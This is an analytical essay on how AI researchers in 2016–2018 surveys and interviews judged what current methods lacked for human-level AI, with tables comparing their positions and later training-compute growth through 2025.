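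Grace, Stewart and colleagues didn't know the reason, but suggested several possible ones. Only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Thinking through particular jobs may also have reminded people of difficulties they overlooked when considering "every task". Some may have thought that only occupations involved physical work. Some may also have forgotten that the question was about feasibility and estimated how long employers would take to adopt the machines.

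A smaller change of wording also affected the forecasts. The median answer to how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50 percent chance of existing was 40, but the median answer to how likely it was to exist in 40 years was only 30 percent. AI Impacts found that questions of the second type, which fixed the number of years, consistently led to later forecasts. The team had no evidence about which type was more accurate, so it gave them equal weight.

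These effects persisted when the team repeated the survey, even as the dates changed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey by another team, in which newly contacted researchers gave a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, almost the same as in 2016. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, answers from December 2024 moved that forecast up to 2042 but still put full automation of labor 56 years later, in 2098.

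### Why a late date says little about methods

A forecast several decades away, such as 2061, doesn't imply much about whether researchers thought something important was missing, because the date depended heavily on the question asked. The team assigned the questions at random, so the people who forecast HLMI and those who forecast full automation of labor should have held similar views about methods on average. Their forecasts nevertheless differed by 77 years.

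The definition also helps explain the late dates. A respondent might have expected existing methods to produce a machine as intelligent as a person fairly soon, but thought it would take much longer to build robots that could do every physical task more cheaply than people. AI Impacts gave the strict definition as one reason the 2016 dates were later than those in earlier surveys, despite the rapid progress in machine learning since then.

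Someone who thought scaling would produce HLMI without any conceptual breakthrough could also have given a late date. Suppose he thought current methods would be enough once computing was a million times cheaper. According to the survey, computing costs had fallen by a factor of 20 in ten years. At that rate, a millionfold fall would take about 46 years, so he would answer 2062.

Someone else might have thought that HLMI depended on one missing idea, with a 5 percent chance each year of somebody finding it. The cumulative chance of finding it would pass 50 percent after 14 years. If she expected HLMI to follow quickly, she would give a date around 2030, three decades before the believer in scaling. Some researchers do combine a belief in missing ideas with early dates. In an October 2026 poll reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52 percent of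 103 researchers said AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, while 66 percent said it already existed or would arrive within five years.

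## Interviews published in 2016 and 2017

Researchers had little room to explain their views on methods in the 2016 survey, but in interviews they could describe in their own words what AI still lacked. Two collections of interviews came from within the machine learning field: David Beyer's *The Future of Machine Intelligence* (March 2016) and Andrew Ng's "Heroes of Deep Learning", which began in 2017. The IEEE Spectrum feature of June 2017 included both researchers and futurists. In September 2017, Geoffrey Hinton told the news site Axios that the field should start again.

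Beyer interviewed Anima Anandkumar, Yoshua Bengio, Brendan Frey, Risto Miikkulainen, Benjamin Recht, Daniela Rus, Gurjeet Singh, Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Reza Zadeh. According to the O'Reilly introduction, Frey talked about genomic medicine, Rus about self-driving cars, Singh about topology, and Zadeh about the history of machine learning and a data-processing program called Spark. The table covers the other six, along with Hinton and two of the people who answered IEEE Spectrum.

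None of the remarks in the table answered a direct question about what was needed to get from existing methods to human-level AI, so the last column is a judgement about which of the three positions each remark fits best: current methods (1), new ideas within neural networks (2) or another approach (3).

| Speaker | What prompted the remark | What was missing | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | A question about deep learning's open problems | Unsupervised learning, and learning from less data | 2 |
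| Bengio | A question about challenges he hoped to address | Unsupervised learning and reasoning | 2 |
| Vinyals | A question about the greatest unsolved problems | A way to tell right answers from wrong ones | Probably 2 |
| Miikkulainen | A question about the most exciting direction of his research | A way to evolve the parts of complex systems | 2 or 3 |
| Anandkumar | None (made in passing) | Unsupervised learning | Unclear |
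| Recht | A question about combining two fields | Protection against worst cases | None |
| Hinton, to Ng | A question about how his thinking had changed | Unsupervised learning | 2 |
| Hinton, to Axios | Informal conversation | A replacement for backpropagation | 2 |
| Marcus | "How far will machine learning take us?" | Stronger techniques for language and common sense | 2 or 3 |
| Schmidhuber | A question about dates | Cheaper computing | 1 |

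### Learning without labels

Beyer asked Sutskever, then at Google, about the theoretical problems in "making deep learning as successful as it can be". Sutskever named learning from less data and the closely related problem of unsupervised learning. He expected progress there to bring new ideas and an explosion of applications. Supervised learning has a clear target, because with enough data a low error on the training examples means a low error on new ones. Sutskever knew of no such target for unsupervised learning and said he couldn't "even articulate what it is we want". He was still convinced that the explanation was "right under our noses".

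Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, gave Beyer a similar answer in *Machines that dream* when asked which challenges he hoped to address in the coming years. People can't label everything in the world, he said, and children mostly learn without labels. He wanted programs that would learn about causes by observing. A person can imagine the result of turning into oncoming traffic without living through it, and Bengio wanted machines to make the same kind of prediction. As a test, researchers showed a network many pictures of cars and had it produce a picture of a new car. In early 2016 the results were still blurry. Bengio thought that fully autonomous unsupervised learning "might take decades".

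Anandkumar, then at the University of California, Irvine, described her research to Beyer in *Learning in higher dimensions*. She said machine learning researchers "by and large" agreed that unsupervised learning was one of the key unsolved challenges. If she was right, the view was common well beyond these collections. But she gave no evidence, and a key challenge in machine learning isn't necessarily an obstacle to human-level AI.

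Hinton said much the same in the *Geoffrey Hinton interview* that opened Ng's series. He had decided by the early 1990s that most human learning was unsupervised, and he still thought unsupervised learning would be "absolutely crucial" in the long run. But he admitted that supervised learning was what had worked over the previous ten years or so. Ng replied that many senior people in deep learning, himself included, were excited about unsupervised learning but had almost no idea how to do it.

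These four researchers meant different things by "unsupervised learning". Sutskever wanted to prepare a network for a later task, for example by having it watch YouTube videos before it learned to recognise objects. Bengio wanted a model of how the world works. Anandkumar was looking for hidden factors in data, such as the topics of a set of documents. Hinton counted predicting the next item in a series as supervised learning, because the next item acts as the label. Others could call this unsupervised, since no person has to write the labels. The choice of definition affects any later judgement about whether researchers found the missing ingredient.

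### Memory, reasoning and search

Vinyals, another Google researcher, thought that a machine that could read and understand a book was "not too distant", though he said five years might be too soon. In *Sequence-to-sequence machine learning*, Beyer asked him about the greatest unsolved problems, and Vinyals raised the question of how to tell correct answers from incorrect ones and measure how wrong an answer is.

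Earlier in the conversation, Vinyals had also discussed memory. A recurrent network processes a text one word at a time and carries information forward, but it could typically retain information over only 10 to 15 words, because the training signal shrinks at each step as it passes back through the text. A modified design called long short-term memory had extended the range to 300 or 400 words. Vinyals expected more memory and computing power to allow longer sequences, but he said it was still an open question what it means to represent knowledge. He therefore expected progress to come partly from hardware and partly from new ideas.

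Sutskever's preferred way to get more from less data was attention, which lets a network select which parts of its input to process. An attention model compares a query with every word in a sentence, gives the most similar words the most weight, and takes a weighted average. Attention was a new idea, but it kept the basic method of deep learning. Backpropagation can train the whole procedure, and existing software could already run it. But the model had to process the entire input at every step, which was fine for a sentence of 100 words but impractical for a document of 10,000. Sutskever thought a really smart system would "surely" have attention.

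Bengio's other missing ingredient was reasoning, which he expected to pursue inside neural networks rather than through a hybrid system. He noted that manipulating symbols used to belong to classical AI, but that neural networks had recently begun to work with data structures and stored memories. A supporter of symbolic AI could have seen the same gap as a reason to look beyond neural networks.

Miikkulainen, of the University of Texas at Austin, wanted to change how researchers found good networks. His programs evolved them through variation and selection. He told Beyer (2015), in *Evolutionary computation*, about a robot arm whose main motor his team had accidentally disabled. The search took five times longer than usual, but it found a way to swing the arm so that momentum turned the robot towards its target. He contrasted such surprises with deep learning, which he said mostly learned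 tasks people already knew how to do.

He thought the open problem was how to find "stepping stones", components that evolution could build into complex systems. Solving it, he believed, was crucial for making agents that learn throughout their lives, use memory well and communicate. His approach is hard to classify because it produces neural networks but replaces the usual way of training them. He also expected it to benefit from more computing power, because evolutionary algorithms can test many candidates at once.

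Recht, of the University of California, Berkeley, was concerned with safety. Machine learning researchers usually aim for good average performance, while engineers in control theory, the discipline behind autopilots, prepare for the worst case. In an interview with Beyer (2015), *Machine learning in the wild*, he proposed combining control theory with reinforcement learning for uses such as self-driving cars. He also called it one of machine learning's "main conceits" that enough data would allow any prediction, but he didn't connect this doubt about relying on data alone to human-level AI.

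### Hinton's call to start again

Hinton spoke to Axios on 13 September 2017, on the sidelines of an AI conference in Toronto. *What Neural Nets Really Are* reproduces the beginning of the Axios story, in which he said he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation and said, "My view is throw it all away and start again". Analytics India Magazine's *Back propagation* quotes two of his reasons, which were that he didn't think the brain worked that way and that "we clearly don't need all the labeled data". According to the passage reprinted in Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017), he thought major progress would probably require entirely new methods. Other scientists at the conference disagreed and said backpropagation still had a core role in AI's future.

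Hinton's remarks carried weight because he had co-written the 1986 paper that made backpropagation famous. He said the future depended on "some graduate student who is deeply suspicious of everything I have said", and the psychologist Gary Marcus used the remark as an epigraph in his paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*.

But Hinton had recently told Ng that if backpropagation was a really good way to learn, evolution could surely have found a way to implement it, and that the brain probably used something "quite close to it". He called neuroscientists' view that this was implausible "just silly". He must have spoken to Ng before he spoke to Axios, because his interview was the first in Ng's series and insideHPC's *Heroes of Deep Learning* (2017) carried a later one, with Ian Goodfellow, in August. He may have changed his mind or spoken more loosely at the conference.

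Hinton's own proposal at the time, capsules, kept much of deep learning, and he still planned to train them with labels and backpropagation. A capsule is a group of artificial neurons that together describe one thing in an image, including its position, orientation and colour. Suppose one capsule has found a possible mouth and another a possible nose. Each predicts the position and other properties of the face it would belong to. If the predictions agree, the network treats the mouth and nose as parts of the same face, because such detailed agreement is unlikely by chance. Hinton hoped this would help networks learn from limited data and recognise objects from new viewpoints.

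Two months after the Axios story, Hinton compared capsules with his earlier breakthroughs. The University of Toronto's *With latest AI research, U of T's Geoffrey Hinton aims to improve* (2017) reported that he told the New York Times, "History is going to repeat itself," and then added, "I think". "Throw it all away" therefore fits the second position better than the third, because Hinton wanted to change how neural networks learned, not return to symbolic AI. He told Ng that people who believed thoughts were symbolic expressions had "made a huge mistake", because he saw a thought as a large pattern of neural activity.

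### Who expected scaling to go far

Jürgen Schmidhuber was the most confident. His forecast in IEEE Spectrum rested mainly on the falling price of computing, but he also thought researchers already knew how to build curiosity and creativity into machines that pursue their own goals. "This will scale," he said. That puts him in the first position, though he gave no evidence in his short answer that these methods would reach human level.

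Sutskever also had great faith in large networks, but his argument applied to fewer kinds of problem. Human neurons are slow, yet people recognise objects and speech in a fraction of a second, so their brains can't be using many sequential steps. He concluded that a network with 10 or 15 layers should be able to represent a good solution to such problems, and that the rest was getting the data and training it. The argument doesn't extend easily to writing a proof or planning a project, where a person may think for hours. Even for problems that suited deep learning, he claimed only that a big network would do better than other methods, and he said it might not solve them perfectly.

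In its published questions, Spectrum asked only Marcus, then at New York University, how far machine learning would go. He replied that current techniques "aren't strong enough to solve hard problems in language and common sense". He expected stronger ones eventually, "perhaps fairly different from what we have now", but didn't say whether they would be neural networks. He thought it could take 20 to 50 years for machines to read and reason as fluently as people.

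The other respondents in Spectrum said less about methods. Robin Hanson expected computers as capable as the brain within about a century if engineers managed to copy brains in software, and in two to four centuries otherwise. He didn't say what the slower route would require. Ruchir Puri of IBM thought machines might lack empathy and ingenuity for a long time, but he didn't say what method was missing. The inventor Ray Kurzweil said 2029 and gave no technical reason.

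### Who the editors chose

These collections can't show how common each position was in the field. Beyer acknowledged that for each person he interviewed, dozens of others were also advancing machine learning. He also chose people with distinctive research programmes and mostly asked about those programmes, so Miikkulainen's focus on evolution is unsurprising. The interviewees may have been right about what was missing, but ten other people would have given a different list.

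Ng's selection was narrower. The *AI Heroes* page introduces his guests as "innovators and mavericks of deep learning", and Analytics Vidhya (2018) lists eight of them, including Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun. The series was therefore unlikely to include anyone who thought neural networks were the wrong approach. Much of it was also meant to help students. The published outline of LeCun's episode of *Heroes of Deep Learning* lists his early research, his views on corporate laboratories and his career advice, but doesn't mention obstacles to human-level AI.

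Spectrum had a broader group, which it called "technologists and visionaries". Lucien Crowder (2017) described their beliefs as "all over the lot". Varied answers make a feature livelier, but such a range among ten chosen people doesn't mean opinion in the field was equally divided. The Axios story has a similar problem, because a pioneer who rejects his own method is more newsworthy than the scientists who defended it.

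The agreement about unsupervised learning is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the people who agreed had influenced one another. Ng told Hinton that he had spent much of his first project at Google Brain on unsupervised learning because of Hinton's influence. Hinton replied that he might have misled Ng.

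## The 2018 conference survey and its questions on computing power

In the summer of 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee of Auburn University surveyed people at three AI conferences. In two questions about computing power, they asked whether the computation used to train AI systems would keep growing as fast as it had, and how much faster AI would progress if researchers had unlimited computing power. These questions are more closely related to scaling than any in the 2016 survey, though neither mentions human-level AI.

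### Who answered

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the broader International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) met one after the other in Stockholm from 10 to 19 July. The Human-Level AI conference met in Prague in late August. It combined the annual conferences on AGI and on biologically inspired cognitive architectures with a workshop on joining neural networks to symbolic reasoning, so it included people the 2016 survey could easily have missed.

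Gruetzemacher and colleagues approached attendees at random and emailed the questionnaire to those who agreed to take part. Of the 203 who responded, 164 finished it.

| Conference | Addresses collected | Complete responses | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML and IJCAI | 286 | 119 | 41.6% |
| Human-Level AI | 120 | 45 | 37.5% |
| All | 406 | 164 | 40.4% |

The rates in the table are calculated from the counts. The paper instead gives 37.5 percent for ICML and IJCAI and 50.6 percent for the Human-Level AI conference, probably by mistake. The count of addresses also leaves out people who refused in person, so the true response rate was lower. Attendees of the Human-Level AI conference supplied 27 percent of the complete responses and expected every scenario sooner than the other respondents did.

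### Forecasts in shares of paid tasks

The team measured progress by the share of paid human tasks that AI could do. A task is smaller than a job, so AI might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing any lawyers. The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5 percent of paid human tasks, and expected 40 percent in five years and 60 percent in ten. But the answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

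Respondents then forecast five scenarios. Three involved narrow systems working together, each built for one task or type of task, and two involved a single broadly capable system. The table gives the median forecast for each scenario, in years from 2018.

| Scenario | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems do 50% of tasks | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| Narrow systems do 90% of tasks | 10 | 25 | 50 |
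| One broad system does 90% of tasks | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| Narrow systems do 99% of tasks | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| One broad system does 99% of tasks | 30 | 50 | 100 |

Fifteen people gave answers of more than 5,000 years for the 99 percent scenarios, and the team counted these answers as "never". The abstract of the journal version, *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020), gives 15 years instead of 25 for a 10 percent chance of automating 99 percent of tasks.

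The gap between the dates given for narrow and broad systems is weak evidence of what respondents thought about methods. Someone who thought that only a broad system needed a conceptual breakthrough might have given it a much later date. The median dates for a 50 percent chance differ by only 7.5 years for systems that can do 90 percent of tasks, and don't differ for 99 percent, so perhaps few respondents expected a long wait between the two. But they answered the narrow and broad questions on the same page, which may have made their dates more similar, and some may have thought that even narrow systems would need the same breakthrough to do the last few tasks.

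### OpenAI's chart

Before the computing questions, respondents saw the chart of training computation from OpenAI's *AI and compute*, which Amodei and Hernandez had published on 16 May 2018. Its unit was the petaflop/s-day, about 10<sup>20</sup> arithmetic operations. AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 image recognition contest, trained for five or six days on two graphics processors and used about 0.006 of these units. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that DeepMind presented in 2017, used 300,000 times as much.

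AI Impacts quotes OpenAI's original text, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. OpenAI later changed this to 3.4 months. Either rate is much faster than Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, for which OpenAI first gave a doubling time of 18 months and later two years.

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* analysis attributed the growth partly to better chips but mostly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014, most systems trained on one to eight graphics processors. From 2014 to 2016, the largest used 10 to 100, but adding more brought diminishing returns. New techniques then made it useful to add more, for example by letting a network process far more examples at each step. Scaling therefore also depended on new ideas, though modest ones, and anyone who expected the trend to continue was partly assuming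 that researchers would find more of them.

OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would soon stop. The largest training runs used hardware that cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. But on 10 July, the day the Stockholm conferences opened, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that such rapid growth would soon become unaffordable.

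### How long respondents expected the growth to last

Respondents gave the probability that the trend would continue for five years and for ten. Their combined forecast put the chance of it lasting ten years above 75 percent, so the chance of it lasting five must have been at least as high.

Over ten years, the forecast trend would multiply computation about 21 billion-fold. Even with prices falling at Schmidhuber's rate, a training run that cost one million dollars in 2018 and grew with the trend would cost 210 trillion dollars in 2028, about 200 times what the world was spending on hardware each year.

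Many respondents probably didn't do this multiplication. Some may have taken "continue" to mean only that computation would keep growing exponentially, at whatever rate. The exact rate was easy to lose track of. Gruetzemacher himself listed OpenAI's trend as a doubling every 18 months in a table in *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019).

If respondents did mean the rate on the chart, their answers imply little faith in scaling alone. The median respondent gave narrow systems a 10 percent chance of being able to do 90 percent of human tasks within ten years. Someone who believed this and also gave the computing trend a 75 percent chance of lasting that long could give AI at most about a 13 percent chance (0.10/0.75) of reaching the 90 percent mark if the trend continued. That maximum assumes AI could reach the mark only if the trend continued. This person would think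 that 21 billion times more computation, plus ten years of new ideas, would probably not be enough. But the two figures summarise a whole group, and an individual respondent may have held neither view. A respondent could also have blamed a shortage of data or the difficulty of building robots, rather than a missing idea.

### What training computation did after 2018

AlphaGo Zero used roughly 1.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, according to OpenAI's figures. The table compares later growth from that level with the growth expected if the trend had continued from mid-2018. The estimates for the two later models come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and its estimate for GPT-4 Turbo is imprecise.

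| Time after the survey | Growth if the trend had continued | Large model of that year | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years (2023) | 145,000-fold | OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations | About 150-fold |
| Seven years (2025) | 17 million-fold | xAI's Grok 4, 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations | About 3,300-fold |

By 2023 the trend's projection was too high by a factor of about a thousand. The trend may have stopped holding before anyone filled in the questionnaire. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites a calculation by Alex Lyzhov that GPT-3, the most computation-intensive model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, while the trend would have required an increase of several hundredfold.

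Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 123 systems, compared with OpenAI's original 15, and suggested that OpenAI had drawn one line through two separate trends. The computation used to train ordinary systems had doubled about every six months since 2010. In late 2015, large companies began to train a few systems, starting with AlphaGo, that used around a hundred times more. Computation for these doubled only about every ten months. A line that starts with ordinary systems and ends with AlphaGo Zero includes the jump between the two groups, so it is steeper than either trend. But the second trend was based on only 16 models, and Sevilla and colleagues weren't confident that the two groups were distinct.

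Growth in training computation picked up again after GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates that it has risen about fivefold a year for the leading language models since 2020, doubling roughly every five months. Anyone who expected only that exponential growth would continue has been right so far.

Cost helps explain why the steeper trend did not hold. With prices falling at Schmidhuber's rate, a doubling every 3.5 months would have required spending on the largest training runs to rise nearly sevenfold each year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that it has actually risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Most of the growth in computation still came from spending. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the biggest factor since 2018 has probably been the number of chips used.

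The ten-year forecast runs until 2028. Returning to the 2018 trend by then would require a training run about six million times larger than Grok 4's, which was still the largest known in mid-2026. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching a trillion dollars a year, and that building computing capacity even faster would take dramatic economic changes.

### Unlimited computing power

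The last question was how much faster AI would progress if all researchers had unlimited computing power. Just over half of respondents (51.2 percent, which matches 84 of the 164) expected the rate of progress to at least double.

The question is a rough test of whether people thought computing power or ideas were holding the field back. Someone who thinks only ideas are missing should expect little change, because faster computers would still be running inadequate methods, while someone who thinks current methods suffice should expect an enormous change, because engineers could immediately train networks of any size. By this test, most respondents thought computing power was an important constraint, as did those who answered the 2016 survey's question about hardware costs.

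But doubling the rate of progress is a modest effect for unlimited computing power. It would shorten a 25-year wait to twelve and a half years, and someone who thought scaling would be enough might have expected almost no wait. The 51.2 percent includes anyone who thought that, along with people who expected progress only to double, so the figure can't be used to count them separately.

The test can also fail because computing power helps researchers find ideas. One project in OpenAI's analysis trained 12,800 networks to search for a better design. A researcher who was sure that deep learning lacked something essential might still have expected a large speed-up from more computing power, because it would let her test ideas much faster.

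Some ideas can also substitute for more computing power. OpenAI later calculated that the Transformer, a network design based on attention, outperformed an earlier translation system using 1/61 of the training computation. A researcher might have said that human-level AI needed new ideas because existing methods wasted too much computing power. That waste wouldn't matter if computing power were unlimited, so he would have predicted a huge speed-up even though he held the second position. If he took "unlimited" literally, he might even have counted on methods like AIXI, which no real computer could run.

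A small predicted speed-up is also ambiguous. A respondent who believed in scaling could have thought that networks would soon run out of data, or that companies like Google already had most of the computing power they could use. The question was also about AI progress in general, so someone could have expected much faster progress in image recognition and translation while thinking that human-level AI would require a breakthrough.

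Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported a "general consensus" that unlimited computing power would speed up research. They concluded from this and the task forecasts that experts seemed to expect another decade of progress at the pace of the previous six years. In the journal version's highlights, they went further, writing that the computing forecasts made "extreme labor-displacing AI" plausible within the decade. That conclusion assumes that more computation would let AI do most human work, a point on which researchers disagreed.

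The respondents' reasons would help settle what they meant. The questions had comment boxes, in which 54 people left 119 comments. The team also interviewed experts about the same questions and promised to discuss the interviews and comments in later work. Gruetzemacher's 2020 doctoral dissertation includes interviews, and its abstract mentions "significant insights regarding future progress in AI" from leading experts but doesn't describe those insights.

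## Architects of Intelligence: what the neural network researchers said

While Gruetzemacher's team was collecting questionnaires in the summer of 2018, Martin Ford was finishing long interviews with well-known AI researchers. He asked all of them what stood in the way of human-level AI, so *Architects of Intelligence*, published that November, contains direct answers to a question the surveys had addressed only indirectly. Ford introduced seven of his 23 interviewees as leaders in deep learning. None of the seven said scaling alone would be enough, although two came closer to saying so than the others.

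### How Ford collected the answers

Ford held the interviews between February and August 2018, and nearly all of them lasted at least an hour. His publisher had the recordings transcribed and edited them for clarity. Each interviewee could then revise or expand the text. The answers are therefore more considered than a remark to a reporter at a conference, but readers can't tell which sentences the interviewees added later. The checking also missed some errors. One interview describes AI as a field only 16 years old, presumably because somebody misheard "60".

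Ford chose the interviewees himself and called the choice subjective. He divided them roughly by their attitude to deep learning. The first group consisted of the three pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, along with four others:

- Demis Hassabis, co-founder and head of DeepMind.
- Andrew Ng, who had led AI teams at Google and the Chinese search company Baidu.
- Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research.
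- Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and chief scientist at Google Cloud, who had led the creation of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs behind the 2012 image recognition contest.

Ford described most of the other 16 as agnostics or critics. Five of the seven in the first group worked or had worked for Google or its parent company. LeCun worked for Facebook, and only Bengio had stayed entirely in universities.

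Ford worded his main question differently across the interviews. He asked Ng which "primary breakthroughs" had to occur, and asked Hassabis and Li about the main hurdles. The question to Ng assumed that breakthroughs were needed, so anyone who thought current methods were enough would have had to reject its premise. When discussing the path to AGI, Ford didn't ask any of the seven whether much larger versions of existing networks would be enough. He asked everyone for a date for AGI, but most answered anonymously, so the table includes only what they said about timing in the interviews.

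The last column is a judgement about which position fits best: current methods suffice (1), new ideas are needed within neural networks (2), or another approach is needed (3).

| Researcher | What was missing | Timing | Words that help place the answer | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | A way to learn how the world works by watching it | AGI in perhaps 50 or 100 years | "the main problem we don't know how to solve today" | 2 |
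| Bengio | Causal understanding, unsupervised learning, reasoning | Not in the next few years | "different architectures and different training frameworks" | 2 |
| Hinton | Unsupervised learning, reasoning | 10 to 100 years for a long Turing test | "I don't believe hybrid systems are the answer" | 2 |
| Hassabis | Abstract concepts, transfer of knowledge, language, symbol manipulation | None | "using our new techniques" | 2 |
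| Ng | Unsupervised learning, a better training algorithm | A good chance that AGI is more than a lifetime away | "other algorithms that are much better than backpropagation" | 2 |
| Dean | One model for very many tasks, more computing power | None | "very large computational systems" | Unclear (1 or 2) |
| Li | Learning that doesn't depend on labels | None | "algorithms that are beyond just supervised" | Unclear (2 or 3) |

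### What the three pioneers thought was missing

LeCun gave the most definite answer. He said the main hurdle was getting machines to learn as babies and young animals do, by observing the world. In their first months, before anyone can teach them words, babies learn that a hidden object still exists and that objects have weight and keep their shape. LeCun called the missing method self-supervised learning, in which a program learns how the world behaves without training for a particular task.

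This knowledge is for predicting what will happen. LeCun said a person can learn to drive in about 15 hours without crashing, while a program using the reinforcement learning of the time would have to drive off a cliff 10,000 times before it learned not to. The person already knows what happens to a car that goes over a cliff. A program with a similar internal model could predict the result of each possible action and reject the bad ones without trying them. Researchers called this model-based reinforcement learning, but LeCun said nobody could make it work reliably. Most of the learning would go into building the model, which researchers didn't know how to do.

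He guessed that finding the breakthrough and seeing practical effects from it would take about ten years. Other problems might appear once researchers had solved this one ("We don't know how many mountains are behind it"), so he expected human-level AI to come much later.

Bengio used the same image, with hills instead of mountains, and credited it to LeCun. He said nobody could tell how many more breakthroughs human-level AI would take, and he refused to guess a date. He himself asked whether machines understood the world so poorly only because they lacked training data or computing power, and answered that many researchers thought some basic ingredients were also missing.

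Bengio's main example was understanding cause and effect. Suppose a program is trained on videos of a city in which open umbrellas and wet streets appear together. It can learn to predict one from the other, but it may not learn that opening an umbrella won't make the street wet. It would learn this if it could open an umbrella and observe the street. Bengio therefore favoured programs that act in virtual worlds and observe the results. He thought causal knowledge let people find the right answer in situations very different from any they had experienced.

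Hinton's view is harder to classify. When Ford asked whether unsupervised learning was one of the primary obstacles, he said yes but added that supervised algorithms could already handle one form of it, predicting what happens next. If he was right, researchers could overcome part of the obstacle by using an old algorithm in a different way.

Hinton also thought it would be "quite a long time" before large neural networks could reason as well as people. Reasoning evolved late in humans, he said, and he expected it to come late in machines too. He imagined communities of AI systems that would learn from one another, rather than a single general-purpose machine like the android in *Star Trek*, because a community could take in far more data than one system. Ford then asked about a two-hour Turing test, in which a machine must be indistinguishable from a person in conversation. Hinton thought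 a machine would probably pass in 10 to 100 years, with only a very small chance before the end of the next decade.

Ford also asked about Hinton's reported wish to throw backpropagation away. Explaining the controversial remark months later, Hinton said the report had left out the context. By his account, he had been talking about how the brain works, and meant that if it doesn't use backpropagation, whatever it does use might be worth trying in machines. He said abandoning backpropagation would be "crazy" because all successful deep learning relied on it.

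### Where the pioneers disagreed

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton all wanted machines to depend less on labelled data, but they differed somewhat on what was missing. LeCun emphasised observation and pointed out that babies have few ways to act on the world. Bengio thought a program also needed to act. Hinton thought the learning algorithm already existed, at least for prediction.

Judging by these interviews, LeCun would have thought that training a network to predict the next frame of millions of videos was the right kind of project, but that nobody yet knew how to handle the uncertainty, since most scenes can continue in many ways. Hinton would have seen it as a job for supervised learning. Bengio might have doubted that the network would learn what causes what.

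They also differed about language. Bengio said a computer that only reads text has difficulty understanding what the words mean, and that researchers should link sentences to images, videos or physical objects. LeCun called language an "epiphenomenon", or by-product, of intelligence, and gave the example of orangutans, which he considered almost as smart as people even though they have no language. Hinton's first example of prediction, by contrast, was guessing the next word in a text. These views therefore lead to different conclusions about whether later language models supplied what was missing.

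The three agreed more closely about symbolic AI. Hinton compared supporters of hybrid systems to carmakers who admit that electric motors are good and then use one to inject petrol into the engine. He thought they wanted deep learning as a "low-level servant" for their symbolic reasoning. Bengio was more sympathetic to the aims of symbolic AI but, as he had told Beyer, he still wanted neural networks to do the reasoning, and he didn't consider that a hybrid. When Ford asked whether he expected it all to be neural networks with different architectures, he said yes.

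Another question was how much structure engineers should build into a network before training. LeCun said everyone agreed that some was necessary. His own invention, the convolutional network, uses the same small detectors across the whole image, so a network that has learned to find an ear in one corner doesn't have to learn it again for another. Engineers choose this design in advance because they know objects can appear anywhere. LeCun said that he, Hinton and Bengio doubted that machines would need much specialised structure in the long run. He pointed out that the brain's cortex looks very similar all over, even though different parts do different work.

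Bengio made a related point when Ford brought up newborn babies' ability to recognise faces, which Ford took as evidence that the brain has more than "raw neurons working on pixels". Bengio replied that these are raw neurons, arranged to respond to a circular shape with two dots inside. He accepted that the arrangement exists before birth, but compared it to the architecture engineers choose for a neural network. The disagreement with supporters of symbolic AI was therefore partly about what kind of structure to build in.

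The pioneers' agreement shouldn't count as three independent judgements. LeCun had worked in Hinton's laboratory as a young researcher. He told Ford that all three pioneers had met in 2003 and planned how to revive interest in neural networks, which he called a "deliberate conspiracy".

### Hassabis and Dean on scale

Hassabis made the statement that sounds most like a belief in scaling when he said reinforcement learning seemed "sufficient once you scale it up enough". He argued from neuroscience. Some neurons release dopamine according to the difference between predicted and actual reward, and the brain uses this signal to strengthen connections. Because the brain is the only known example of general intelligence and uses a form of reinforcement learning, Hassabis concluded that reinforcement learning must be a workable route to general intelligence, though perhaps not the only one.

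The argument gives researchers a reason to keep trying when reinforcement learning stalls, which is how Hassabis said he used it. But it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is enough. The brain learns in several ways, and Hassabis said that supervised and unsupervised learning would be necessary too. He tried to connect unsupervised learning to reinforcement learning by suggesting that some of it might have hidden rewards. For example, the brain releases dopamine when it encounters something new, so a child who seems to be playing without a goal may be getting a reward for exploring.

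He also meant something different by "scale". For a long time, reinforcement learning had worked only on very small problems. DeepMind made it work on video games by adding a deep network to process the screen. That was a new combination of methods, and Hassabis said many of the technical challenges ahead were still unsolved. When Ford asked about the main hurdles to human-level AI, he listed the following:

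- Learning abstract concepts and using them in unfamiliar tasks, which he considered the most important.
- Understanding language better.
- Manipulating symbols as older AI systems did, but with the new techniques.

He said DeepMind was a long way from all of these. That puts him in the second position, despite his remark about scaling.

Dean's view was closer to the first. He said the big problem was that engineers typically collected labelled data for one task and trained a model that could do nothing else. He wanted a single model that could do hundreds of thousands of things and use what it had learned to pick up new tasks faster and with less data. He said that someone who can unscrew one kind of jar lid already knows most of what they need to unscrew another kind.

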